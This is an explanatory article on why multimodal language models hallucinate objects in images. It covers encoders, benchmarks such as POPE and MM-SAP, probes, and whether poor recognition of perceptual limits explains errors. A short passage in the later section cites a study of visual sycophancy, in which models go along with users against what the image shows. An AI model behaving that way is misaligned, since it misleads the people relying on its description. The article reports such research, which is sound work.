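# Hallucination in multimodal language models: whether it stems from failures to recognise perceptual limits

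## How a multimodal model answers from an image, and what counts as hallucination

A multimodal language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Researchers also call them vision-language models, LVLMs or MLLMs; "multimodal model" here covers them all. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and documents, interpret medical scans and operate software from screenshots.

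Multimodal language models often describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) documented the problem in earlier, small captioning systems, which described benches and tables in photographs that had none. One explanation for why it persists is that a model does not recognise what it cannot see, and so answers when it should hold back. Rival explanations are that the model's visual processing misses detail, that the model fails to use evidence it holds, or that it relies on expectations learned from text. Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of how a model gets from an image to an answer.

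### From photograph to first word

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a living room, 896 pixels on each side, and asks, "Is there a lamp in this image?" In most current designs, the photograph passes through a visual encoder, then a connector, then a language model. Qwen3-VL, an openly available model family from Alibaba, is a convenient example because *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its parts in detail.

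The visual encoder is a network that turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, one for each patch, or small square of pixels. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph becomes a grid of 56 by 56, or 3,136 patches, each holding 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each). *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains the standard design for beginners. The encoder multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. Each layer uses attention, an operation that computes an attention weight for each pair of patches and mixes their contents accordingly. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of lampshade also reflects the stand below it and the wall behind. Vectors like these, which a network computes afresh for each input, are its activations. The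 network's own weights, which include the learned matrix, stay the same from one photograph to the next.

The connector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. A language model works on tokens, usually words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector of fixed length. Qwen3-VL's connector merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector of that length, called a visual token. The formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 visual tokens for this photograph, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A lamp at the far end of the room, 30 pixels tall, might fall within one square or be spread across four that also contain parts of the curtain. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, which helps preserve low-level detail.

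The language model now receives one long sequence, the 784 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question. Each token can attend only to those before it. As Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, point out, the visual tokens therefore take no account of a question that comes after them, while the question's tokens can look up visual information:

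$$\text{Attention}(Q_{\text{text}}, K_{\text{vision}}, V_{\text{vision}}) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{text}} K_{\text{vision}}^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V_{\text{vision}}$$

Here each text token supplies a query vector (a row of $Q$), and each visual token supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The better a query matches a key, the more that key's value contributes to the text token's updated representation. Each query and key vector has $d_k$ entries, and dividing by the square root of $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing too large.

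After the final layer the model produces a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "Yes" has a logit of 4, "No" has 3 and everything else is negligible, "Yes" gets a probability of about 73% and "No" about 27%. The model emits "Yes", appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next token. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write the whole process as a product, which in compact form is

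$$P(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i})$$

where $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. Nothing in the formula forces $v$ to matter. A model that derives "Yes" from the wording of the question alone satisfies it just as well. Nor does the formula contain a separate step that checks whether $v$ holds enough evidence: "I can't tell" competes for probability on the same terms as any other reply.

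Some models have no separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained both designs from scratch with equal computation and found the encoder-free one weaker on visual questions but about equal on text. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, extrapolate from their own training runs that encoder-free models will catch up well within the training budgets of today's flagship models, though it will take them longer on tasks that rely heavily on perception. The early layers of the language model do the encoder's work in these models, so one can still ask whether a detail was ever encoded, but the boundary between encoding and later processing is less clear.

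### What training rewards

Developers usually build a multimodal model in stages. They first train the visual encoder alone, often by having it match images with their captions. According to Brown and colleagues, SigLIP 2, the encoder that Qwen3-VL starts from, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples. In the next stage, alignment, developers train only the connector and hold the encoder and the language model fixed. The Qwen Team used about 67 billion tokens for alignment, then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. Instruction tuning follows, using examples that each consist of an image, an instruction and a good response. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

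Once the parts are joined, the usual training objective scores only the text. Shapourian and colleagues explain that developers leave visual tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, because the model never has to generate them. A visual detail therefore lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict a word in a caption or answer.

The instruction examples also shape what a model does when unsure. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), notes that most of these examples are conversations about things that are in the image. Questions whose correct answer is "No" are rare, and so are refusals to answer. The survey links this imbalance to yes-bias, a tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the question. If a model with a strong yes-bias is asked whether a room contains a lamp, it will be right whenever there is one, so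 its correct answers are not evidence that it detected the lamp.

### What counts as hallucination

For images, hallucination generally means text that does not match the visual content. In their survey, Bai and colleagues divide it into errors about objects, attributes and relations. Reporting a lamp in a room without one is an object error, and calling a lamp's green shade red is an attribute error. A relation error describes the right things in the wrong arrangement, as when a caption places a lamp behind the desk it stands on, an example from *Hal-Eval* (2024). The survey uses "object hallucination" for all three, but the narrower sense of stating that an object is in an image when it is not is more useful for the lamp question.

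Most hallucination research does not count omissions as hallucinations, because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything in the image. But if a model answers "No" when asked whether there is a lamp, and one is in plain view, the answer is still wrong, and some measures penalise it.

Errors of world knowledge also need to be distinguished from errors in reading the image. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates faithfulness errors, which contradict the image, from factuality errors, which contradict established knowledge. Its example of a factuality error is a model that identifies the Louvre in Paris as the Egyptian pyramids. The distinction is not always clear, because a model could make that mistake either by not knowing what the Louvre looks like or by registering a triangular shape and missing the glass.

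*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) judges outputs against a chosen reference, such as an image, a document or the world at large, with a rule for handling conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by that reference. Claims can also be "unknown", and those do not automatically count as hallucinations. Suppose the reference is the photograph, and one corner is too dark to make out. "There is a lamp in the corner" is then unknown, so a model that asserts it has not hallucinated in this strict sense, although it has claimed more than it had evidence for. Hallucination and answering without evidence overlap heavily, but they are separate faults, and a benchmark for the first may not detect the second.

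### Two standard measures

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, scores free descriptions. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better on both $\text{CHAIR}_i$ and $\text{CHAIR}_s$. One example caption describes a woman on a cell phone sitting on a bench, but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is therefore false, and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 for that caption. The two metrics can give different scores over a set of captions. If four captions mention ten objects in total and two of those objects are absent, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 2/10, or 0.20. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/4, or 0.25, if both false mentions are in the same caption,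 and 0.50 if they are in different captions.

The scoring uses a list of 80 everyday object types from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, plus synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". Lamps are not on the list, so inventing one would not affect a model's score.

CHAIR scores also depend on how the request is worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the early multimodal model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The second request produced longer texts, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, which suggests that a model can lower its score by writing less.

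That instability led Li's team to propose POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks direct questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The named object is absent in half the questions. The main test used 500 photographs with six questions each. It has three versions of increasing difficulty, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them at random, the popular version draws them from the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version draws them from the objects that most often appear alongside what the photograph shows, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse on the desk. InstructBLIP, the best model in the original test, scored 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

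For example, a test might have ten yes-or-no questions, five about objects in the image and five about objects that are not. Precision is the share of "Yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of present objects that get a "Yes", and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model | "Yes" to present | "Yes" to absent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 71% | 100% | 83% |
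| Cautious | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Always yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

A model that always answers "Yes" is right about every present object and wrong about every absent one. Since the two groups are the same size, it scores exactly 50% without using the image. A model called MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every question in two of the three versions. Its F1 of 66.67 looks better than its accuracy, and F1 was the headline metric, so F1 has to be read alongside the share of "Yes" answers. In the table's first two rows, the eager model hallucinates twice and the cautious one never does, yet their accuracy is equal and the eager model has the higher F1.

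Models' answers on POPE are consistent with what they write unprompted. Li and colleagues checked 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP had said were absent, and none appeared in its captions. But *DASH* (2025) reports that the benchmark is now saturated, because current models give few false "Yes" answers and so many of those are due to faulty labels. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels, which noticeably changed the ranking of models. POPE is also limited for studying perceptual limits because it doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell", so a confident mistake and a wrong guess get the same score.

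### Where the lamp answer can go wrong

Suppose the living room has no lamp, but there is a coat stand with a pale hat on top in the far corner. When asked whether the room has a lamp, the model answers "Yes".

- The encoder may never have captured the detail that distinguishes the hat from a lampshade, which is a representation failure.
- The detail may have reached the language model, which then did not use it, a utilisation failure.
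- Living rooms in text usually have lamps, and that expectation, a language prior, may have outweighed what the image showed.
- The corner may lie beyond a perceptual limit, the point past which the model lacks the visual evidence it needs, and the model answered anyway instead of abstaining.

These failures can occur together. For instance, a representation failure leaves a gap in the model's evidence, and the model makes a false statement instead of abstaining.

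### Looking inside: linear probes and AUROC

The word "Yes" looks the same in all of these cases, so researchers also examine the model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic tool for this, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To build a probe for lamps, a researcher runs many labelled photographs through the model and records the activation vector $h$ at some layer for each one. The researcher then trains a simple classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so that the result is high for photographs with a lamp and low for the rest. The model stays unchanged. If the probe works on new photographs, the activations at that layer contain information that separates the two groups, in a form that a simple classifier can use.

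A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. A probe meant to detect lamps might also have learned to detect bedside tables, if the two appear together in its training photographs. A probe's failure is ambiguous too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would recover. To show that a model relies on some information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

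Researchers often evaluate probes and other scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, a probe might give three photographs with a lamp scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without a lamp scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The photograph with a lamp scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

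Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold for answering "Yes". The difference is large for a model with a yes-bias. Suppose such a model is asked whether each of four photographs contains a lamp, and its probability of answering "Yes" is 0.99 and 0.97 for the two with a lamp and 0.80 and 0.70 for the two without. It answers "Yes" all four times, so its accuracy is 50%. But its AUROC is 1.0, because it gives both photographs with a lamp a higher probability than either photograph without one.

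## The claim that models hallucinate because they do not recognise what they cannot see

The main source for this claim is the benchmark paper *MM-SAP*, in which Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) suggest that hallucinations are "partially" due to models' difficulty in understanding what they can and cannot perceive from an image. They call the missing ability self-awareness in perception. A more neutral name is "perceptual self-knowledge", meaning a model's ability to tell which questions about an image it can answer from what it sees.

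Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. The introduction to *MM-SAP* calls limited self-awareness "a key reason" for hallucination. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness*, attribute hallucinations about blur, noise, lighting and similar features to an absence of clear self-awareness, without qualification. The claim that poor self-awareness partially explains hallucination is hard to refute, because almost any contribution would satisfy it. A more useful question is how much hallucination it explains, and through what mechanism.

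### The knowledge quadrant

Researchers who study text-only language models sort a model's information into a two-by-two grid, the knowledge quadrant. One axis is whether the model has the information. The other is whether it judges its own position correctly. For a photograph of a living room with a green lamp, the four cells might look like this:

| | Judges its position correctly | Misjudges its position |
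|---|---|---|
| Has the information | Known known: it says that the lampshade is green | Unknown known: it could have named the colour, but declines |
| Lacks the information | Known unknown: asked who bought the lamp, it declines | Unknown unknown: asked who bought the lamp, it names someone |

Wang and colleagues extend the grid to images by dividing visual information into three kinds. They treat basic visual information, such as colour and shape, as known to every model, because they assume that training has taught these concepts. They treat information beyond the image, such as a smell, as unknown to every model. The third kind is visual knowledge, such as the ability to recognise a landmark or a brand, which some models have and others lack.

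### Question sets and scores

MM-SAP has one set of multiple-choice questions for each kind of information. Every question has four ordinary options and a fifth for declining to answer.

- BasicVisQA has 400 questions on eight types of basic visual information. Most come from an existing dataset, and the team wrote 150 more to make the set harder.
- KnowVisQA has 350 questions on animals and plants, brands and products, art, landmarks, food, and organisations.
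- BeyondVisQA has 400 questions that the image cannot answer. They ask about nonexistent objects, background facts, events before or after the photograph, hidden or blurred details, sounds and smells, and quantities that nobody could work out from the picture.

The benchmark gives credit for right answers and for warranted refusals:

$$\text{score}_{kk} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{score}_{ku} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{warranted refusals}}{\text{all questions}}$$

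The letters stand for "known knowns" and "known unknowns", and the two scores add up to the self-awareness score, $\text{score}_{sa}$. A refusal is always warranted on BeyondVisQA and never on BasicVisQA. On KnowVisQA it depends on the model. For each refusal there, the team removes the refusal option and asks again, and if the model picks a wrong option, its earlier refusal counts as warranted.

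The counts below come from the published percentages for GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time. Some counts are fractions because each score is an average of five runs with the options shuffled.

| Question set | Questions | Right answers | Warranted refusals | Other refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicVisQA | 400 | 252.8 | 0 | 22.2 | 125.0 |
| KnowVisQA | 350 | 222.6 | 42.2 | 14.4 | 70.8 |
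| BeyondVisQA | 400 | 0 | 309.0 | 0 | 91.0 |
| Total | 1,150 | 475.4 | 351.2 | 36.6 | 286.8 |

GPT-4V's $\text{score}_{kk}$ is therefore 475.4/1,150, or 41.34, and its $\text{score}_{ku}$ is 351.2/1,150, or 30.54. These add up to a self-awareness score of 71.88. The $\text{score}_{kk}$ looks low partly because no model can give a right answer on BeyondVisQA, which caps it at 65.2.

### What the benchmark found in 2024

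The team tested thirteen models, some open (anyone could download their weights) and others closed (available only through the developer's service). The closed models scored much higher.

| Model | Type | BasicVisQA, right | BeyondVisQA, refused | Self-awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7b | Open | 60.75% | 25.70% | 44.50 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7b | Open | 73.05% | 37.55% | 54.97 |
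| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Closed | 62.75% | 52.25% | 62.18 |
| GPT-4V | Closed | 63.20% | 77.25% | 71.88 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Closed | 75.00% | 70.25% | 75.41 |

GPT-4V finished 17 points ahead of InternLM-XComposer2, the best open model, mostly because it declined many more of the unanswerable questions. InternLM-XComposer2 gave slightly more right answers over the whole benchmark, with a $\text{score}_{kk}$ of 41.69 against 41.34. These models date from early 2024, and the ranking has not lasted. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested unprompted abstention on videos and found that all three open Qwen3-VL models scored above all five versions of GPT-5.

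Wang and colleagues also tested an instruction to reply "Sorry, I can't help with it" when the model did not know the answer. This made the models more cautious, including on questions they would have got right. GPT-4V's refusals on BeyondVisQA rose from 77.25% to 87.00%, but its right answers on BasicVisQA fell from 63.20% to 58.85%. Across all three sets, it gained about 56 warranted refusals and lost about 33 right answers, for a net gain of two points. The open model InfMLLM-7b gained about five points, and ShareGPT4V-7b gained less than one and a half.

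### From low scores to hallucination

These results show that the models of 2024 often answered when they should have declined, but not that this is why models hallucinate. Wang and colleagues say that the connection between self-awareness and hallucination was unexplored, but they do not compare their scores with CHAIR, POPE or any other hallucination benchmark. Even a strong correlation across thirteen models would be weak evidence of a causal link, since a better-built model may both see more and decline more appropriately.

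Later comparisons give the link little support. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models for visual sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user against what the image shows, and found its measures partly independent of the models' susceptibility on POPE's adversarial version. Sycophancy is not poor self-knowledge, but both involve an answer that departs from the available evidence. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained two models to abstain and saw their POPE scores change by less than one point, but POPE offers no way to abstain, so its scores could hardly have shown an improvement.

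Part of the link is also true by definition. Suppose a photograph contains no dog, and a question asks what colour the dog's collar is. The answer "red" counts both as a failure to recognise an unanswerable question and as a hallucination, so it can't be evidence that the first causes the second. In the other BeyondVisQA categories, a model can fail to recognise its limits without hallucinating in the strict sense of Liu, Gangal and colleagues. If it says that a kitchen smells of coffee, the photograph neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates hallucination, which concerns the accuracy of the output, from honesty, which concerns whether the model recognises that it can answer reliably.

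A more serious problem is that the benchmark treats basic visual questions as known. GPT-4V answered 125 of the 400 BasicVisQA questions wrongly, about 31%. These questions ask about things in plain view, such as colour, and the 125 errors make up 44% of all its wrong answers on the benchmark. In each case the model did not have the right answer but answered anyway, which is the behaviour the claim tries to explain. Yet if GPT-4V had declined all 125, its self-awareness score would have stayed at 71.88. The benchmark is therefore most informative about questions that no model could answer and least informative about errors of ordinary perception, where self-knowledge would be most useful.

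Several of the same researchers later changed the scoring in *Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). They argue that it is hard to establish which questions a model "knows", and that these differ from model to model. They give one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. On that scale, GPT-4V's BasicVisQA result is (252.8 − 125)/400, or about 32 out of 100. If it had refused the 125 questions it got wrong, it would have scored about 63.

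The treatment of KnowVisQA has a smaller flaw. Once the refusal option is removed, a model guessing at random among the four remaining options will be right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess makes a sensible refusal look like a mistake. The paper reports that GPT-4V picked the right option on 26.19% of the questions it had refused. That is close to chance, so nearly all of its refusals may have been justified. InfMLLM-7b was right on 42.47% of the questions it had refused, which suggests that it could have answered some of them.

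The combined score also rewards indiscriminate refusal. LLaVA-7b answered 46% of KnowVisQA questions correctly, so if it had refused every question in the benchmark, about 54% of its KnowVisQA refusals would have counted as warranted. Together with the 400 refusals on BeyondVisQA, these would have given it a self-awareness score of about 51, well above its actual score of 44.50.

A model can recognise some unanswerable questions from their wording alone. It can decline a question about smells, for example, because no photograph records a smell. That shows some understanding of photographs in general, but not of what the model can see in a particular one. He and Chen tested other benchmarks for clues in the wording by training a small classifier on a model's activations for the question text, without the image. On one benchmark, MM-UPD, the classifier identified the unanswerable questions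 with 90% accuracy. They did not test MM-SAP. Including a refusal option among the answers also helps a model decline, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may make models look more self-aware than they would in open conversation.

### Three limits on what a model can see

"What it cannot see" covers several situations. Suppose again that someone asks whether there is a lamp in the far corner of the living room.

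Sometimes an image lacks the evidence needed to answer a question, for example because the photograph cuts off the relevant corner or the corner is too dark to make out. No improvement to the model could supply the missing detail, so the model should abstain. *Drawing the Line* calls this limit the extrinsic boundary.

In a representation failure, the visual encoder loses evidence that is visible in the image. For example, a coat stand with a hat on it may be in plain view, but the encoder gives it much the same vectors as it would give a lamp.

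Evidence is unread when the encoder's vectors distinguish the hat from a lampshade but the language model does not use the difference (a utilisation failure). Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that unread evidence calls for better use of the existing encoder, while lost evidence calls for a better encoder.

*Drawing the Line* groups lost and unread evidence with missing world knowledge under a single "intrinsic boundary". This grouping works for users, who only need to know whether to trust an answer, but it obscures how much harder some limits are to recognise than others. Absent evidence often leaves traces in the image, such as a dark region or an object cut off by the frame, while lost evidence may leave none. If the encoder produces the same vectors for a hat and a lampshade, the model cannot tell from those vectors that it might confuse the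 two. It could only learn from experience that its perception of small objects in far corners is unreliable. When evidence is unread, abstaining is better than giving a false answer but worse than giving the correct one, which the model already has the information to do.

### Three failures of self-knowledge

A model that runs into one of these limits and answers anyway may do so for different reasons.

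Nothing in the model's activations separates questions it can answer from questions it can't, so the model has no basis for abstaining.

The activations separate the two kinds of question, but the difference has little effect on the model's output. This resembles a utilisation failure, except that the unused information is about the evidence rather than the lamp. He and Chen suspect that training is responsible, because it overwhelmingly rewards models for producing answers.

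**A misplaced threshold.** The signal affects the answer, but the model answers at a level of confidence where it ought to decline.

Text-only experiments support the idea of a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain and an instruction to play safe. They used the model's confidence in the first round to predict its abstentions in the second. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its first-round confidence was about 77%. With the option to abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of the questions to 13.4%, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, abstained on only 4% of the questions.

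To test whether confidence was the cause, Kumaran's team used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, steering from low towards high confidence cut abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%.

Whether a threshold is misplaced depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - k(1-p)$ points from answering, which is positive only when

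$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in a test that counts only right answers, the model should always answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. GPT-4o's 77% would be the best threshold if the penalty were a little over three times the reward.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides a way to separate weak signals from misplaced thresholds. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies it to hallucination, and distinguishes sensitivity (how well a system tells signal from noise) from its criterion (how readily it responds). For abstention, let $H$ be the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and $F$ the share of answerable questions that it declines. Sensitivity is then

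$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that declines both kinds of question equally often has a $d'$ of zero, however cautious it is.

A rough $d'$ can be calculated from the MM-SAP results if BeyondVisQA questions are treated as unanswerable and BasicVisQA questions as answerable. LLaVA-7b declined 25.70% of the unanswerable questions and 1.30% of the answerable ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.6. GPT-4V declined 77.25% and 5.55%, for a $d'$ of about 2.3. GPT-4V was more sensitive, but it also had a much lower threshold for declining. If LLaVA-7b had kept its own sensitivity but used GPT-4V's threshold, it would have declined about 64% of the unanswerable questions and 11% of the answerable ones. On these assumptions, most of the difference between the two models' refusal rates on BeyondVisQA came from their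 different thresholds. Clues in the questions' wording may account for some of both models' sensitivity.

### Why a hallucination usually has two causes

Call the interpretation of the image that an answer relies on the model's percept. For a model to hallucinate, its percept usually has to be wrong, and it also has to answer instead of abstaining:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = P(\text{wrong percept}) \times \left(1 - P(\text{abstains} \mid \text{wrong percept})\right)$$

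Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions about clear photographs and misperceives the photograph in 200 of them. It abstains on 10% of those 200 and on 2% of the other 800. The 180 misperceived cases it still answers are hallucinations. The table compares three ways to halve that number.

| Change | Wrong percepts | Abstains when wrong | Abstains when right | Hallucinations | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
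| None | 200 | 10% | 2% | 180 | 784 |
| Better perception | 100 | 10% | 2% | 90 | 882 |
| Better self-knowledge | 200 | 55% | 2% | 90 | 784 |
| Lower bar for abstaining, same signal | 200 | 55% | 26% | 90 | 593 |

Better perception and better self-knowledge each remove 90 hallucinations, and a perfect version of either would remove all 180. Poor perception and poor self-knowledge could therefore each be responsible for 100% of the hallucinations, in the sense that fixing either one would eliminate them. Because the shares don't have to add up to 100%, "partially" is an awkward word for this kind of cause. Reducing hallucination by improving one also does not show that the other was sound, whether the experiment improves self-knowledge through abstention training or perception through a better encoder.

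In the last row, $d'$ stays at the original model's 0.77, but the model abstains more readily. It hallucinates as rarely as the models in the two rows above, but it loses 191 right answers. Anyone who measured only hallucinations would find the three changes equally good.

The equation has exceptions. A model can misperceive an image and still answer correctly by luck, as when it mistakes a coat stand for a lamp in a room that has a lamp elsewhere. It can also perceive the image correctly and then add a stock detail late in a long description. When the evidence is absent from the image, better perception and abstention are no longer interchangeable fixes, because no encoder can recover what the camera did not record. Most of GPT-4V's 91 wrong answers on BeyondVisQA are of this kind, and only abstaining or correcting the question could have prevented them. For its 125 wrong answers on BasicVisQA,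 better perception would have been more useful than abstention, since it would also have given the user an answer.

### What each version predicts

The different versions of the claim, and the rival view that perception is the main problem, lead to different expectations:

| Version | A probe for answerability | A request for caution | What should reduce hallucination most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | AUROC near 0.5 | Refusals rise about equally on answerable and unanswerable questions | Training or better perception that creates a signal |
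| Blocked signal | AUROC well above 0.5 in models that seldom abstain | Little effect, unless the request makes the model assess the evidence | Training or steering that connects the signal to the answer |
| Misplaced threshold | AUROC well above 0.5, with output confidence also informative | More warranted refusals and fewer right answers, with $d'$ unchanged | Heavier penalties for wrong answers |
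| Poor perception | Either result is possible | Fewer wrong answers, but no new right ones | A better encoder, or better use of what it encodes |

Prompt wording seems to move thresholds. *Represented but misread* (2026) varied the pressures on text-only models to favour one response over another. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had hit a ceiling or floor, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity did so in only three. The refusal prompt in MM-SAP fits this pattern, since it produced more warranted refusals but fewer right answers.

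A weak or blocked signal also seems to contribute, because if thresholds were the whole problem, some models should by chance have a good one and abstain at the right times. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, including some that an obstruction made unanswerable. Some models abstained fairly often but were frequently wrong to do so. Others abstained rarely and with better judgement, but missed most of the unanswerable questions. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained).

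Zhu and colleagues added random noise to images and put the same unanswerable questions to five models. A model that registers missing evidence should refuse more often as the picture gets worse, but refusals generally became less common. This may not show that the models fail to register missing evidence, because the questions were already unanswerable with clean images. Many depended on noticing that a premise did not fit the scene, and noise makes that harder to notice, so the drop in refusals could reflect poorer perception.

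He and Chen provide a sharper test by asking models the same questions in two ways. When asked simply to answer, three closed models abstained on 16.3% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones. When asked outright whether each question was answerable, they rejected 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, but also 31.6% of the answerable ones. The criterion clearly moved, but if that were the only change, a model that rejected 31.6% of the answerable questions would have rejected only about 72% of the unanswerable ones. The $d'$ calculated from these averages roughly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.1.

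A misplaced threshold cannot explain that increase. The signal may be blocked, meaning that the model already has the information but uses it only when asked directly. Or the direct question may make the model run a check that it otherwise never runs. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to examine the model's activations while it answers normally.

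## Whether the visual encoder captures the needed detail

The main rival explanation is representation failure, in which the visual encoder loses the detail needed to answer a question. The remedy would then be a better encoder rather than better recognition of perceptual limits.

There are good reasons to suspect that the encoder loses needed detail. In most designs it processes the image before the question enters the computation, so it has to compress the image without information about which details the question will require. Many encoders were also trained on captions. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), an encoder from OpenAI, was trained to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make CLIP preserve that detail. Many open multimodal models, including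 LLaVA, use CLIP or its close relative SigLIP.

### Image pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes

The argument that the encoder misses needed detail goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which searched two large image collections for pairs of images that look different to people but that CLIP encodes as nearly identical vectors. To find these "CLIP-blind pairs" automatically, the paper used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1.

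The team wrote 300 questions about 150 of these pairs and named the benchmark MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). One question asks whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models the team tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, or 37 of the 150 pairs.

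Tong and colleagues then sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP-style models on each. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that multimodal models may inherit the encoder's weaknesses, but a correlation across nine patterns is weak evidence, and some patterns may be hard for any system.

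A high similarity score also doesn't mean that the difference has disappeared. For two vectors of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them, the squared distance is

$$\lVert a-b \rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos\theta)$$

Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, nearly a third of their length. If part of that difference consistently tracks which way the dog is facing, a later layer could learn to use it.

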